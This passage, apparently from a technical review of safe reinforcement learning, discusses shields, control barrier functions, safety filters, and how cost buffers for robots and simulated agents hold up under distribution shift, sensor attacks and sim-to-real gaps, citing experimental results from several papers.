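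A threshold that applies to one step at a time doesn't limit the risk of a whole episode. If each of 100 independent steps has a 1% chance of an accident, the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

To keep the total at 1%, the user would need a threshold of about 0.01% per step. Jansen and colleagues' rule accounts for risk beyond the next step, but it has the same weakness. Each check assumes the agent will act as safely as possible from the next step on, even though the shield will let it take another risk at that step.

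*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) tested a shield variant that limits the difference between the two risks instead of their ratio. In a power-management task where the user accepted a 1% chance of failure, a reward-seeking agent behind this shield failed with a probability of 48%, the same as with no shield.

They also proved that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are problems in which every shield either lets some policy exceed the limit or interferes with a policy that meets it. In a version of their example set in the warehouse, the robot goes to the north aisle on half its shifts and to the south aisle on the rest. Each aisle has a shortcut with a 10% chance of a collision, and the user accepts a collision on at most 5% of shifts. The robot meets this limit if it always takes the shortcut in one aisle and never in the other,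 but exceeds it if it always takes both. When the robot proposes the northern shortcut, the shield can't observe what the robot would have done in the south, so the shield can't tell whether the policy meets the limit.

Heck and colleagues' optimistic shield allows both shortcuts, on the assumption that the robot would have been careful in the other aisle, and the risk is 10%. Their pessimistic shield blocks both, on the opposite assumption. A "saturated" shield chooses one aisle and allows as much as the limit permits. It must keep to that aisle for the whole episode. If it chose only after the robot arrived, it could allow the northern shortcut on northern shifts and the southern one on southern shifts.

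*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids the problem by adding a risk allowance to the state, much as other methods add the remaining cost budget. The agent divides this allowance among the possible next states. If the allowance is q and an action leads to state s′ with probability P(s′), the new allowances must satisfy:

sum over s′ of P(s′) × q(s′) ≤ q

Each q(s′) must also be at least the lowest risk achievable from s′. With an allowance of 5%, the robot can assign 10% to the north aisle and nothing to the south. The agent now chooses which aisle gets the risk, instead of the shield. The paper proves that the best policy this shield allows is the best of all safe policies, provided the environment has finitely many states and the designer knows its safety-relevant dynamics. An agent that trains well inside this shield is therefore a spender.

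A shield can also use up the allowed risk by itself. Heck and colleagues built shields that at first allow only the safest actions. The shields then keep adding choices from an agent's logs, as long as the riskiest policy they allow stays within the limit. On four small simulated tasks with three limits each, a reward-seeking agent behind such a shield had a failure probability that matched the limit to three decimals in eight of 12 cases. An agent trained to prefer safe choices matched the limit in two. Neither agent had trained with the shield, so they couldn't have learned to exploit its threshold.

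Another way to limit accumulated risk is to judge several steps together. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability that an "option", a skill lasting several steps, will finish safely. In simulated navigation tasks, this made training considerably safer than checking single steps, with about the same task performance. Risk still adds up across options, though more slowly. Ten options with a 1% risk each have a total risk of about 10%.

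### Slowing down before the boundary

A control barrier function limits how fast a robot can approach a boundary. Let h be a quantity that is positive in the safe region and zero on its edge, such as the distance to the oil in metres. The filter requires:

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

This limits a robot driving straight at the oil to a speed of α times its distance from the oil. With α = 0.5 per second, it can drive at 2 m/s from 4 metres away and at 0.5 m/s from 1 metre away, and at the edge it has to stop. It can get arbitrarily close to the edge, and can stay there if it starts there, but it can't cross. A robot that earns more reward near the oil will therefore still keep close to the boundary, and any buffer again has to be included in h.

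Other filters leave the agent's actions alone until it reaches the edge of the states from which it can still be kept safe, and then a failsafe controller takes over. Suppose the robot drives at 2 m/s and can brake at 1 m/s², so it needs 2 metres to stop. This kind of filter does nothing until the robot is 2 metres from the oil, then brakes fully and stops it at the oil's edge. The barrier function above starts to slow it at 4 metres.

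Both filters permit the same final position, but the last-moment filter is faster. It brings the robot from 4 metres away to the edge in 3 seconds, while under the barrier function the robot needs more than 7 seconds to get within 10 centimetres. The barrier function slows the robot gradually, which leaves room for error. If the brakes are 10% weaker than modelled, the last-moment filter lets the robot slide 22 centimetres into the oil. Under the barrier function, the robot exceeds its speed limit very slightly for less than half a second and is back within it while still more than 3 metres from the oil.

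How well the filter works depends on α and h. With α = 2, the robot could drive at 2 m/s only 1 metre from the oil, which is too close to stop in time. Ganai, Gong and colleagues note in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that there is no systematic way to find a valid barrier function for complicated systems, and that the region it certifies as safe can be too small. When the region is too small, the filter adds a buffer that nobody chose. Reachability analysis can calculate the largest safe region, but the computation grows rapidly with the number of state variables. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) consider the classic version infeasible for systems with more than four.

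### How the correction affects what the agent learns

An agent that trains behind a filter learns from the corrected outcome. Suppose the robot proposes to cut across the oil and the filter steers it along the edge. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two ways to credit the result to an action. If the proposal gets the reward for the quick trip along the edge, unsafe proposals can become part of the best policy. If the proposal gets a penalty, the agent learns to avoid it, but the final policy may still contain unsafe proposals. The shield has to stay on after training in both cases.

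*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) uses a shield that adjusts the probability of each of the policy's actions according to how safe the action seems. The training algorithm can calculate how a change in the policy will affect the adjusted probabilities.

Krasowski and colleagues compared three kinds of correction on a simulated pendulum and a simulated drone moving in a vertical plane, with five learning algorithms and ten seeds each. Masking let the agent choose only among safe actions, replacement swapped an unsafe action for a random safe one, and projection swapped it for the nearest safe one. No filtered agent broke a safety rule, while unfiltered agents still did after training converged.

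On the drone task, replacement earned the most reward on average and intervened much less often than projection. This may be because projection gives the agent almost what it proposed, so it loses little by proposing an unsafe action, while replacement disrupts its plan with a random action. Projection also tends to put the agent on the edge of the safe set, where fewer safe actions remain at the next step and hardly any remain after a few unsafe proposals in a row. Krasowski and colleagues suggest projecting to a point inside the edge, with a learned margin.

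Subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward for each intervention gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, for both replacement and projection. But fewer interventions don't show that an agent stays well inside the filter's limit, because a policy that always proposes an action exactly at that limit never triggers the filter.

Such a penalty can keep the agent some distance from the filter's threshold while it explores. Suppose the filter intervenes 30 centimetres from the oil and exploration shifts the robot's position by up to 10 centimetres. With a large enough penalty, the robot should aim for 40 centimetres so that no random shift triggers the filter. Once exploration stops, the robot can aim for 30 without being penalised, so further training could remove the extra 10.

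### Removing the filter

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, tested what happens when the filter goes away. A simulated drone had to follow a figure of eight in five seconds, with a maximum return of 250. The permitted space was 5% smaller than the figure, so perfect tracking would break the limit. The filter simulated the drone's path 20 steps ahead and made the smallest correction that kept a safe path available. Each setting had five training runs:

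| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| No filter, violation penalty of 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| Filter, correction penalty of 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% |
| Filter, correction penalty of 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction penalty of 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |
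| Filter, correction penalty of 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.22% |

The few violations with a filter came from deliberately softening the constraints during training. In the final tests, every policy broke a constraint with the filter off, and none did with it on.

The policies that trained without a filter got higher returns when it was absent, as one would expect if agents could gain by exceeding the limit. Without the filter, the policies that had trained with it and a small penalty were no longer safe, and their returns fell by at least 85%. They had come to depend on the filter's corrections both to maintain the safety buffer and to follow the figure at all.

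With a penalty of 10, the average return was the same with and without the filter, although it varied much more without it (a standard deviation of 50, compared with 14). Larger penalties also reduced violations in the unfiltered tests, but didn't eliminate them. The form of the penalty helps to explain this. At each step the agent received:

reward − α × (size of the correction)²

Here α is the weight of the penalty. The penalty is zero for any action that the filter accepts, including one right on the edge, so it discourages the agent from relying on corrections but doesn't reward it for staying further from the edge. A user who wants the policy itself to keep a buffer would have to penalise closeness to the edge, or train with a stricter filter than the one used after training. Even then, the results with the filter off suggest testing the policy alone before trusting it.

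Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues wanted good performance with the filter on, and training with the filter works well for that. It raised the return by 7% compared with training with neither a filter nor a penalty, and made the flight smoother. Agents trained without a filter may keep pushing against it once it is added, which causes jerky motion. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training behind a filter need not lower the best performance achievable within the constraints. A buffer can still lower performance, because a filter with a buffer enforces tighter constraints.

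### Errors in the filter's model

A filter's own buffer often covers errors in its model. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues compared a real drone's predicted and actual movements and found errors as large as 0.1267. Because there were many outliers, they designed the filter for errors up to 0.0515, the average plus three standard deviations. The formal guarantee therefore doesn't cover the largest errors they measured, but covering those would have left the drone less room to fly.

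Some shields learn their model during training. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates its estimated transition probabilities, the shield and the policy together. *ProSh* (2025) bases its safety guarantee on a learned estimate of risk, which is least reliable early in training, when the agent also explores most. The paper suggests adding a risk margin that adapts to the estimate's accuracy. Like the statistical margins described earlier, this margin would shrink as the estimate improved.

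## Testing whether the buffer survives changed conditions

Suppose every cost is 25% higher in use than in training because the real floor is more slippery than the simulated one. The robot with a cautious and a fast policy keeps the mix it learned. If it trained with an inner limit of 20, its average cost rises to 25, the true limit. If it trained with a limit of 25, its cost rises to 31.25. A buffer of m below a true limit of d covers a proportional rise of up to m/(d − m). To cover a rise of 50%, the user would need an inner limit of about 16.7.

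Real changes seldom raise all costs by the same proportion. With an inner limit of 20, the robot takes the cautious route in 62.5% of episodes and the fast route in 37.5%. A leak that adds 8 to the cost of each cautious episode raises the average cost by 0.625 × 8 = 5, which uses up the whole buffer. On the fast route, it would take an increase of about 13.3 per episode to use up the buffer. The buffer therefore absorbs a smaller increase per episode on the route the robot takes more often.

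A change can also create cost where there was none. Suppose the warehouse robot drives 200 steps per shift along a line 10 centimetres from the oil. Those steps add no cost at first, but if the patch spreads by 20 centimetres, they add 200. A robot that keeps a metre away would have the same cost as before. A user who knows only the size of the buffer can't predict these changes in cost, and has to freeze the policy, change the conditions and measure the cost again.

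### Seven algorithms on unseen patients

In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) ran such a test on simulated people with diabetes. Every five minutes, the agent can recommend an insulin dose, a meal or both, based on glucose readings and recent history. It can't observe how sensitive the patient is to insulin or how fast the patient absorbs food. The patients fell into nine groups, one for each combination of three age groups and three conditions (type 1 diabetes, type 2 with an insulin pump, and type 2 without one). In each group, Kwon and colleagues trained eight algorithms on a single patient and tested the resulting policies on nine others.

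They used two clinical measures. Time in range is the share of time glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL, and should be above 80%. The risk index combines the dangers of low and high glucose, and should be below 5.

| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, unseen patients | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, unseen patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.3 | 5.9 |
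| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.3 | 20.0 |

Seven algorithms met both criteria on the training patients but missed both on unseen patients. The eighth, PCPO, never learned the task. Both tests lasted seven simulated days, so the worse results come from the change of patients.

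A larger margin in training helped only a little on unseen patients. FOCOPS's time in range was 5.3 points higher than TRPO-Lagrangian's on the training patients but only 1.0 point higher on the unseen ones. Across the seven algorithms, each extra point of time in range in training was associated with about half a point more on unseen patients, where none of the algorithms reached 80%.

These margins differ from slack under the cost limit, which was 100 for every algorithm during training. The cost combines low glucose, high glucose and rapid changes. Kwon and colleagues checked that lower cost goes with lower clinical risk, but time in range doesn't show how much of the 100 a policy used. With only one limit, the results also don't show whether a stricter one would have helped.

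### A margin as large as the prediction error

Kwon and colleagues then added a shield to the finished policies. At each step, the shield:

1. takes the insulin doses that the policy favours most and pairs each with every possible meal size;
2. predicts the patient's glucose over the next two hours for each pair;
3. makes a pair much less likely if the lowest predicted value is under 80 mg/dL, or if the highest comes too close to 180.

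Since the clinical limit for low glucose is 70, the shield has a buffer of 10. Their theorem gives the required buffer size. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − α, the prediction is never more than ε above the true glucose at any time in the two hours. If the shield's threshold is 70 + ε, any action it permits keeps the true glucose at 70 or above for those two hours with probability at least 1 − α. This follows because the lowest predicted value is at least 70 + ε and the true value is at most ε lower.

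The buffer therefore has to be as large as the prediction error for the patient using the system. Kwon and colleagues chose a buffer of 10 because it was about twice the predictor's typical error of 4.4 on held-out data. On unseen patients, the average error ranged from 8 to 30 and exceeded 10 in five of the nine groups. It was highest, at 30, for children with type 1 diabetes. To cover even that average error, the shield would need thresholds of 100 and 150, which would leave a band only 50 mg/dL wide. Like the policies, the shield had a buffer that was sized under easier conditions than it had to work in. The predictor already adapts to each patient's recent data, and designers could probably use the same data to set the buffer.

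The shield still helped a lot. Pairing each of the seven competent algorithms with each type of diabetes gives 21 combinations. Only two met both clinical criteria without the shield, compared with 14 with it. The largest gain was for PPO-Lagrangian in type 2 diabetes with a pump, where time in range rose by 14 percentage points to 93%. The shield intervened in 17% to 34% of decisions, so much of the improvement depended on keeping it switched on.

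The shield couldn't raise PCPO's time in range above 45%, because it only reweights actions that the policy already proposes. In type 2 diabetes without a pump, glucose stayed in range slightly longer under three algorithms but varied more. The predictive check switches off when glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dL, because small errors there had triggered repeated, unnecessary meals. That range covers the shield's buffer and the 10 mg/dL below it, so there the shield relies mostly on the policy and a few fixed rules.

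A wider buffer is not always safer when there is danger on both sides. Kwon and colleagues also tested a shield with fixed rules, which blocks insulin doses whenever glucose is below 100 and falling. For PPO-Lagrangian in type 1 diabetes, the results were:

| Shield | Time in range | Low-glucose events | High-glucose events |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7% | 13.3% | 2.0% |
| Fixed rules | 73.2% | 3.5% | 14.2% |
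| Predictive | 85.8% | 4.0% | 2.4% |

The fixed rules prevented most of the low readings but caused so many high ones that the patients were worse off than with no shield.

### A low cost close to the hazard

Sensor errors can make an agent exceed its cost limit even when its environment hasn't changed. Liu and colleagues tested this in their 2022 paper on "tempting" problems. In one task, Car-Run, a car earns reward for driving fast between two boundary lines. It incurs a cost for each step in which it exceeds a speed limit or crosses a line. An episode has 200 steps, and the cost limit was 5. After training with PPO and a PID-controlled multiplier, the car had an average cost of 0.16.

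Liu and colleagues then shifted each number in the car's observations by up to 0.05. Random shifts raised the average cost to 16.7. They also wrote two attack programs that search at each step for the most harmful shift. One seeks the highest future cost and the other the highest future reward, which in a tempting problem requires exceeding the limit. Each raised the cost to 184. Attacks on three other constrained algorithms raised cost on this task from near zero to between 23 and 168.

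The car must have been driving just below the speed limit all along, even though it had left 97% of its cost limit unused. Under attack, its return rose by only 11%, from 561 to 625. Return in this task mostly measures distance covered, so the car was probably driving about a tenth faster, and that was enough for it to incur cost on almost every step. An evaluator who saw only the unused cost limit could easily have called the car a keeper, because driving just below the speed limit incurs the same zero cost as crawling.

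To make the policies more robust, Liu and colleagues trained them on observations that an attacker had shifted, and increased the size of the shifts during training. The table compares ordinary training with training against the cost-seeking attacker. Return is measured without sensor errors, and cost under attack is the higher of the two attackers' average costs.

| Task | Return, ordinary training | Return, attack training | Cost under attack, ordinary training | Cost under attack, attack training |
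|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 | 506 | 184 | 0.02 |
| Drone-Run | 346 | 263 | 79 | 13.5 |
| Ant-Run | 703 | 615 | 121 | 5.3 |
| Car-Circle | 447 | 270 | 89 | 9.0 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 | 310 | 24 | 11.2 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 | 122 | 81 | 9.0 |

Attack training greatly reduced the cost on five tasks and roughly halved it on Drone-Circle, but the policies lost between 10% and 56% of their return. They also learned a buffer mainly against the attacker they trained with. They stayed within the limit of 5 on all six tasks under the cost-seeking attacker but exceeded it on five under the reward-seeking one. In theory, a policy that is safe against the worst possible cost-seeking attacker is safe against every other attacker, but the programs only approximate the worst case, so the guarantee doesn't apply here.

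Training with random errors gave much narrower protection. On Car-Run, it cut the cost under random errors from 16.7 to 1.0 with almost no loss of return, but the attackers still raised the cost to 184. This less demanding training may be enough for a user who expects ordinary sensor noise.

Liu and colleagues also derived a bound on the extra expected cost when an error affects a single step:

extra cost ≤ 2Lε × c_max × (p + γ/(1 − γ))

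Here ε is the largest possible error, L measures how sharply the policy reacts to a change in its observations, c_max is the highest cost of one step, and p is the highest probability of entering an unsafe state on the next step. They conclude from p that a safe policy should keep its distance from unsafe states. This is good advice, but the bound gives it little support. With their discount factor γ of 0.995, γ/(1 − γ) is 199, while p can't exceed 1. Keeping a distance therefore changes the bound by at most half a percent, whereas halving L halves it.

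These experiments tested algorithms that are now several years old. But the mismatch they exposed comes from the cost itself, so an agent trained with a newer algorithm and a cost of 0 or 1 would still have no incentive to stay well below the speed limit.

### A larger buffer where simulators disagree

A real robot will slide, bend and respond a little differently from its simulation. Developers often address this with domain randomisation, which means training the policy in many simulated versions of the world, each with different values for properties such as friction and mass. If there is a cost limit d, the average cost over these versions must be at most d.

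*SPiDR* (As, Qu et al., 2025) gives an example in which an agent trained to stay within its safety limit in every simulator breaks that limit in reality, however close the simulators are to the real conditions. The agent chooses once between two actions. In every simulator, the first action leads to a rewarding but costly state with a probability of 51%, and the second with a probability of 50%. The real probabilities are 52% and 51%. If the limit is 51%, training picks the first action, and the real agent breaks the limit. The agent had used its whole limit in simulation, which left no room for an error of one percentage point. A buffer of one point would have prevented this.

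For the general case, As and colleagues prove that:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + γL/(1 − γ) × average mismatch

The mismatch is the distance between the next state in a simulator and the next state in reality, averaged over the situations the policy gets into in simulation. When the next state is partly random, the mismatch uses the distance between the two distributions. L is now the most that expected future cost can change per unit of change in the state. With γ = 0.99, an average mismatch of 1 centimetre and L = 2 per metre, the last term is 99 × 2 × 0.01, or about 2. A policy needs a smaller buffer if it stays where the simulators are accurate.

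Nobody can measure the mismatch without data from the real robot, so the method SPiDR estimates it from differences between simulators' predictions. At each step, several simulators with different settings predict the next state from the same state and action. SPiDR multiplies the variance of these predictions by a weight that the user chooses and adds the result to the cost. An ordinary constrained algorithm then trains on the total with the original limit d. If the added cost is at least as large as the true mismatch term, the cost on the real robot provably stays within d.

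That condition can fail when the simulators all make the same mistake. In the two-action example, the simulators are identical, so their predictions differ only by chance, and by almost the same amount for both actions. The extra cost then works like an ordinary lower limit. As and colleagues' analysis of the variance also assumes that reality is close to the mix of simulators, and includes an error term that more simulation can't remove.

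In six simulated tasks where training and test conditions differed, SPiDR stayed within the limit every time, while neither domain randomisation nor training in a single simulator did so reliably. In one of these tasks, which involved a race car, the training simulator left out some effects that were present in the test, and only SPiDR stayed within the limit. Eight simulators were enough to keep SPiDR within the limit in the three tasks where As and colleagues varied the number of simulators.

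They also tested the policies on two real robots, a remote-controlled race car in five trials and a four-legged Unitree Go1 in ten. Policies from domain randomisation met the limit in simulation but broke it by a wide margin on both robots, while SPiDR's policies met it on both. The race car also did its task better with SPiDR, because the domain randomisation policy drove so fast that it often overshot the target. On the Go1, the two methods lost about the same amount of performance between simulation and the real robot.

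The main comparisons were with domain randomisation, a single simulator and a robust method called RAMU. None of them used domain randomisation with a stricter limit, so the results don't show that the extra cost has to depend on where the simulators disagree.

For example, suppose the warehouse has two oily patches, and a shortcut across either takes five steps on oil in simulation and saves the same time. The simulators agree on the number of steps for patch A but not for patch B, where the real number could be as high as ten. With an inner limit of 20, the robot takes four shortcuts and has no reason to prefer A. If it always uses B, its real cost can reach 40. To keep the real cost within 25 even then, a uniform buffer would have to lower the inner limit to 12.5, which allows an average of two and a half shortcuts per shift. If training instead adds a cost of 5 to each shortcut across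 B, the robot can take five shortcuts across A under the full limit of 25.

If the simulators agree about both patches but all real costs are 25% higher than simulated, disagreement adds no extra cost. The robot trains right up to the limit of 25 and has a real cost of 31.25. With a uniform buffer of 5, it would have trained to an inner limit of 20 and had a real cost of 25. A user who worries about both kinds of error can add the extra cost for disagreement and also train with an inner limit, though the robot may then avoid places that are safe in reality but uncertain in simulation.

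### Tightening the shield as conditions change

In all these tests, the policy stayed fixed after conditions changed. If the two-policy robot keeps learning after costs rise by 25%, it can bring its average cost back to 20 by running fast in 27.5% of episodes instead of 37.5%. The buffer then has to cover the extra cost only while the robot adjusts.

Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, proposes a shield that becomes stricter when conditions are about to change faster than the agent can adjust. One neural network summarises recent experience as a list of numbers, called the context, and another forecasts the context a short time ahead. The distance between the present and forecast contexts, A, measures the coming change. The method compares it with C, a size of change after which the agent recovered quickly enough during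 training. The highest predicted risk that the shield accepts is then:

τ = τ₀ − λ × max(0, A/C − 1)

With τ₀ = 0.3 and λ = 0.1, a forecast change twice as large as C lowers the threshold to 0.2, while a change smaller than C leaves it unchanged. If the policy proposes an action whose predicted risk is above the threshold, the shield replaces it with the permitted action that has the lowest predicted risk, or with a cautious fallback if no action is permitted.

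The supporting theory assumes that risk changes smoothly with the context and that the shield ranks actions correctly by risk. It also relies on C, which seems to be its weakest part. Tomashevskiy sets C from the changes the agent recovered from, without counting how often it failed to recover from changes of the same size. One recovery from a large change could therefore raise C even if the agent failed to recover from nine others like it.

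The test used a simulated car that merges into traffic. At each step, there was a 50% chance that the traffic switched to another pattern, with different density, speed and aggressiveness. One version of the method used the shield, another subtracted a penalty from the reward during learning when the forecast change exceeded C, and a third did both. The share of steps with a safety violation, averaged over ten runs, was:

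| Version | First 1,000 steps after a switch | 3,000 to 5,000 steps after a switch | Worst 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 6.90% | 6.98% | 8.40% |
| Reward penalty | 5.60% | 5.98% | 4.15% |
| Shield | 5.10% | 3.08% | 3.35% |
| Both | 4.40% | 4.02% | 5.35% |

The combined version had the fewest violations soon after a switch, but its confidence interval overlaps with that of the shield alone, which did better on the other two measures. The distinction between early and late is also doubtful, because a switch occurred on about half of all steps, so every window of 1,000 steps contains hundreds of switches. Consistent with this, the unprotected agent had nearly the same violation rate in both periods. Such frequent switching probably also leaves little to forecast.

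The results are good evidence that shielding reduced violations in this task, but much weaker evidence that adjusting the threshold did. None of the four versions had a shield with a fixed threshold, and a slightly stricter fixed threshold might have prevented as many violations. Tomashevskiy also did not fully analyse how well the cars did their task.

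## Judging whether a trained agent spends, keeps or aims for its buffer

If the warehouse robot finishes training with a cost of 24 under a limit of 25, it could be a spender, an aimer or just clumsy. A tester can't tell which from one cost figure or its distance from the limit, and has to change the limit and see how cost and return respond.

### The test procedure

1. Train an agent with no limit and measure its cost. For the warehouse robot this is 50.
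2. Train at several limits below and above that cost, such as 10, 25, 40, 60 and 100.
3. Freeze each final policy, run it on new episodes, and plot its cost and return against the limit.
4. Change the buffer while keeping the true limit fixed.
5. Change the conditions, once with the policy frozen and once with training switched on.
6. Report every training run separately, along with the worst episodes.

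The tester can tell a keeper from a spender at limits below 50, and can identify an aimer at limits above 50, where its cost keeps rising while its return stays flat or falls. Below 50, the tester needs to measure the gap between cost and limit as well as the slope of cost against limit, because a keeper's cost can also rise one for one with the limit. For example, the cost of the robot with the logarithmic barrier settled 4 below the limit when the limit was 25 and when it was 40.

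Freezing the policy matters because training logs can include costs from policies that no longer exist. Lim and Yoo (2026), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*, point out that when thousands of simulations run in parallel, the policy may change many times during one episode. The logged cost of that episode then includes the cost of actions that older policies chose.

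For the limits above 50, a tester can add an oily patch in an empty corner, far from any parcel or route, so that extra cost incurred there is useless. A clumsy robot may wander into the patch, but it should do so equally often under limits of 60 and 100. If the robot spends more time there when the limit is higher, it is an aimer.

With an ordinary Lagrange multiplier, the outcome for limits above 50 can be known in advance. If the multiplier starts at zero and cost never exceeds 60 during training, the multiplier stays at zero, so runs with limits of 60 and 100 and the same random seed are identical. The test is more informative for methods that use the limit in other ways, such as boundary-seeking updates or policies that receive a budget as an input.

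Step 4 often needs no new runs, because an algorithm that receives only the number 20 trains the same way whether the true limit is 20 or the user has subtracted a buffer of 5 from 25. New runs are necessary if the buffer is elsewhere, such as in a wider cost zone. The tester should then count steps on the real oil separately from steps on the rim. Some buffers also change during training. Lim and Yoo's method adds two allowances to the estimated cost before comparing it with the true limit, one for sampling error and one for data that start from situations earlier policies created. The tester needs a record of both allowances to distinguish the agent's slack from the algorithm's margin.

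### How many runs and which cost figures

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) measured how much results depend on the number of runs. They trained eight algorithms on eight simulated robot tasks, with 20 seeds each. On average, the 95% confidence interval extended 90% either side of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks, three seeds gave false confidence because the first three runs happened to agree, making the interval narrower than the one from 20 seeds.

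Average cost can also hide how often and how badly an agent exceeds its budget. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports the share of episodes over budget and the average excess, which counts episodes within budget as zero. The paper compares two versions of an agent that adapts to new tasks without changing its network weights. On the HalfCheetah velocity task, the version with the lower average cost exceeded its budget more often, in 15.8% of episodes against 12.3% for the other. On Ant, one version exceeded its budget about half as often as the other (18.4% of episodes against 35.6%), but when it did, the excess averaged about 12 instead of 6, so both had an average excess of about 2.2 across all episodes.

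### Ambiguous results

Several results look like one of the three behaviours but have another possible cause:

| Result | Looks like | Other explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost near the limit, very low return | Aimer | A clumsy agent that the multiplier holds at the limit | Improve training at the same limit |
| Cost rises with the limit, return doesn't | Aimer | A spender that failed to profit from the extra cost | Use limits above the unconstrained agent's cost |
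| Large slack, multiplier at zero | Keeper | Nothing to gain, or the agent hasn't learned the task | Compare with an unconstrained agent |
| Large slack, multiplier above zero | Keeper | Training stopped mid-swing, or the multiplier couldn't fall | Train longer and plot the multiplier |
| Cost hardly changes with the limit | Keeper | The update is too weak to move the cost | Check whether cost is above the limit |

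Clumsy agents are common. Li and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian on six tasks with a cost limit of 20, and its cost ended between 18.5 and 20.8 on all of them. But its return was only 1.8 on Push and 2.6 on Button, compared with 23.5 on Goal. Tomilin and colleagues found an even larger spread within one task. On their Push task, with a limit of 25, PPO-Lagrangian's return ranged from 4.7 to 81.2 when they changed one general learning setting at a time, while its cost stayed between 24.6 and 25.1.

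In one of Tomilin and colleagues' tasks, PPO-Lagrangian also appears to give up almost half its return to keep a buffer, but its penalty on cost may not be the reason. The task is to move a humanoid robot forward under a low ceiling, with a cost limit of 25. Unconstrained PPO had a cost of 20.2 and a return of 5,230, while PPO-Lagrangian had a cost of 6.4 and a return of 2,793. PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier started at zero, and Tomilin and colleagues report that no method exceeded the limit at any point in training. If that is true of every individual run, the penalty was always zero and can't explain the difference. Seeds or other details of the two programs are more likely causes.

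A multiplier that can't fall may also leave slack. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) tested such a multiplier on a task where a car drives to goals. The agent's average cost was 10.0 with a budget of 25, and 4.7 with a budget of 15. The paper attributes the excessive caution to early increases in the multiplier that training could not undo. The budget applied to every episode, so some slack in the average would be normal even if the multiplier could fall.

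Starting training from a different policy can show whether an agent leaves slack because it is stuck in a poor local optimum, a policy that no small change improves. A real keeper should return to its usual distance from the limit wherever training starts. On the hardest level of a walking task, Tomilin and colleagues found that agents trained from scratch left much of the limit unused, while agents that started from an unconstrained policy used more of it. The check doesn't always work, since most agents that started this way on a reaching task ended up over the limit.

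### Applying the test to published results

The returns in the next table come from Spoor and colleagues' published results for the gradient update, averaged over ten seeds. The third and last columns are this report's calculations from those averages.

| Task | Limit raised | Extra cost per unit of limit | Return before | Return after | Change in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 10 to 25 | 0.69 | 42.4 | 41.8 | −1% |
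| Goal | 10 to 25 | 1.10 | 6.6 | 22.8 | more than tripled |
| Button | 10 to 25 | 1.26 | 0.5 | 5.6 | up from near zero |
| Push | 10 to 25 | 1.10 | 0.6 | 4.4 | up from near zero |
| Hopper | 25 to 400 | 0.89 | 1,683 | 1,683 | about 0% |
| Walker2d | 25 to 400 | 0.96 | 3,128 | 3,400 | +9% |
| HalfCheetah | 25 to 400 | 0.78 | 2,746 | 2,940 | +7% |
| Ant | 25 to 400 | 0.79 | 3,387 | 2,727 | −19% |

On Goal, Button and Push, the extra cost came with much more return, as it would for a spender. On the other five tasks, cost rose almost as fast as the limit with little or no extra return. That looks more like aiming, though there are three other explanations for it.

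One possible explanation is that the multiplier fell so low that even a tiny gain in return justified more cost. On Hopper, the fixed multiplier that Spoor and colleagues matched to each limit was 1.11 at a limit of 25 and 0.07 at 400. In their training objective, this reduces the weight on cost from 53% to about 7%. With so little weight on cost, a spender will accept a lot of extra cost for a gain too small to detect. This could explain the results on Circle, Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, but not a real loss of return on Ant.

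Poor local optima could explain the apparent drop in Ant's return when the limit rises from 25 to 400. The policies trained at 25 also comply with a limit of 400, so a perfect learner would never get a lower return at 400. If the drop is real, training at 400 failed to find policies as good as those it found at 25. HalfCheetah shows a similar failure. Agents trained with the gradient update averaged a return of 2,940 at a cost of 315, but a higher return was clearly possible at that cost, because agents with a fixed multiplier averaged 4,089 at a cost of 284.

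The same thing happens in *OmniPiano* (2026), which trained simulated hands to play the piano under four limits on actuator power, from 4.32 to 144. The algorithm CPO played more accurately under the two looser limits, but another algorithm, CUP, was least accurate under the loosest. With three seeds per limit, these differences could also be noise.

Seed noise affects the returns in the table too. On Hopper, the standard error of the change in return is about 46, so a true gain of up to 6% would fit the data. The drop on Ant and the rise on Walker2d are each about two standard errors, and the rise on HalfCheetah is less than one. Noise can't explain the rise in cost, which is at least four standard errors on every task.

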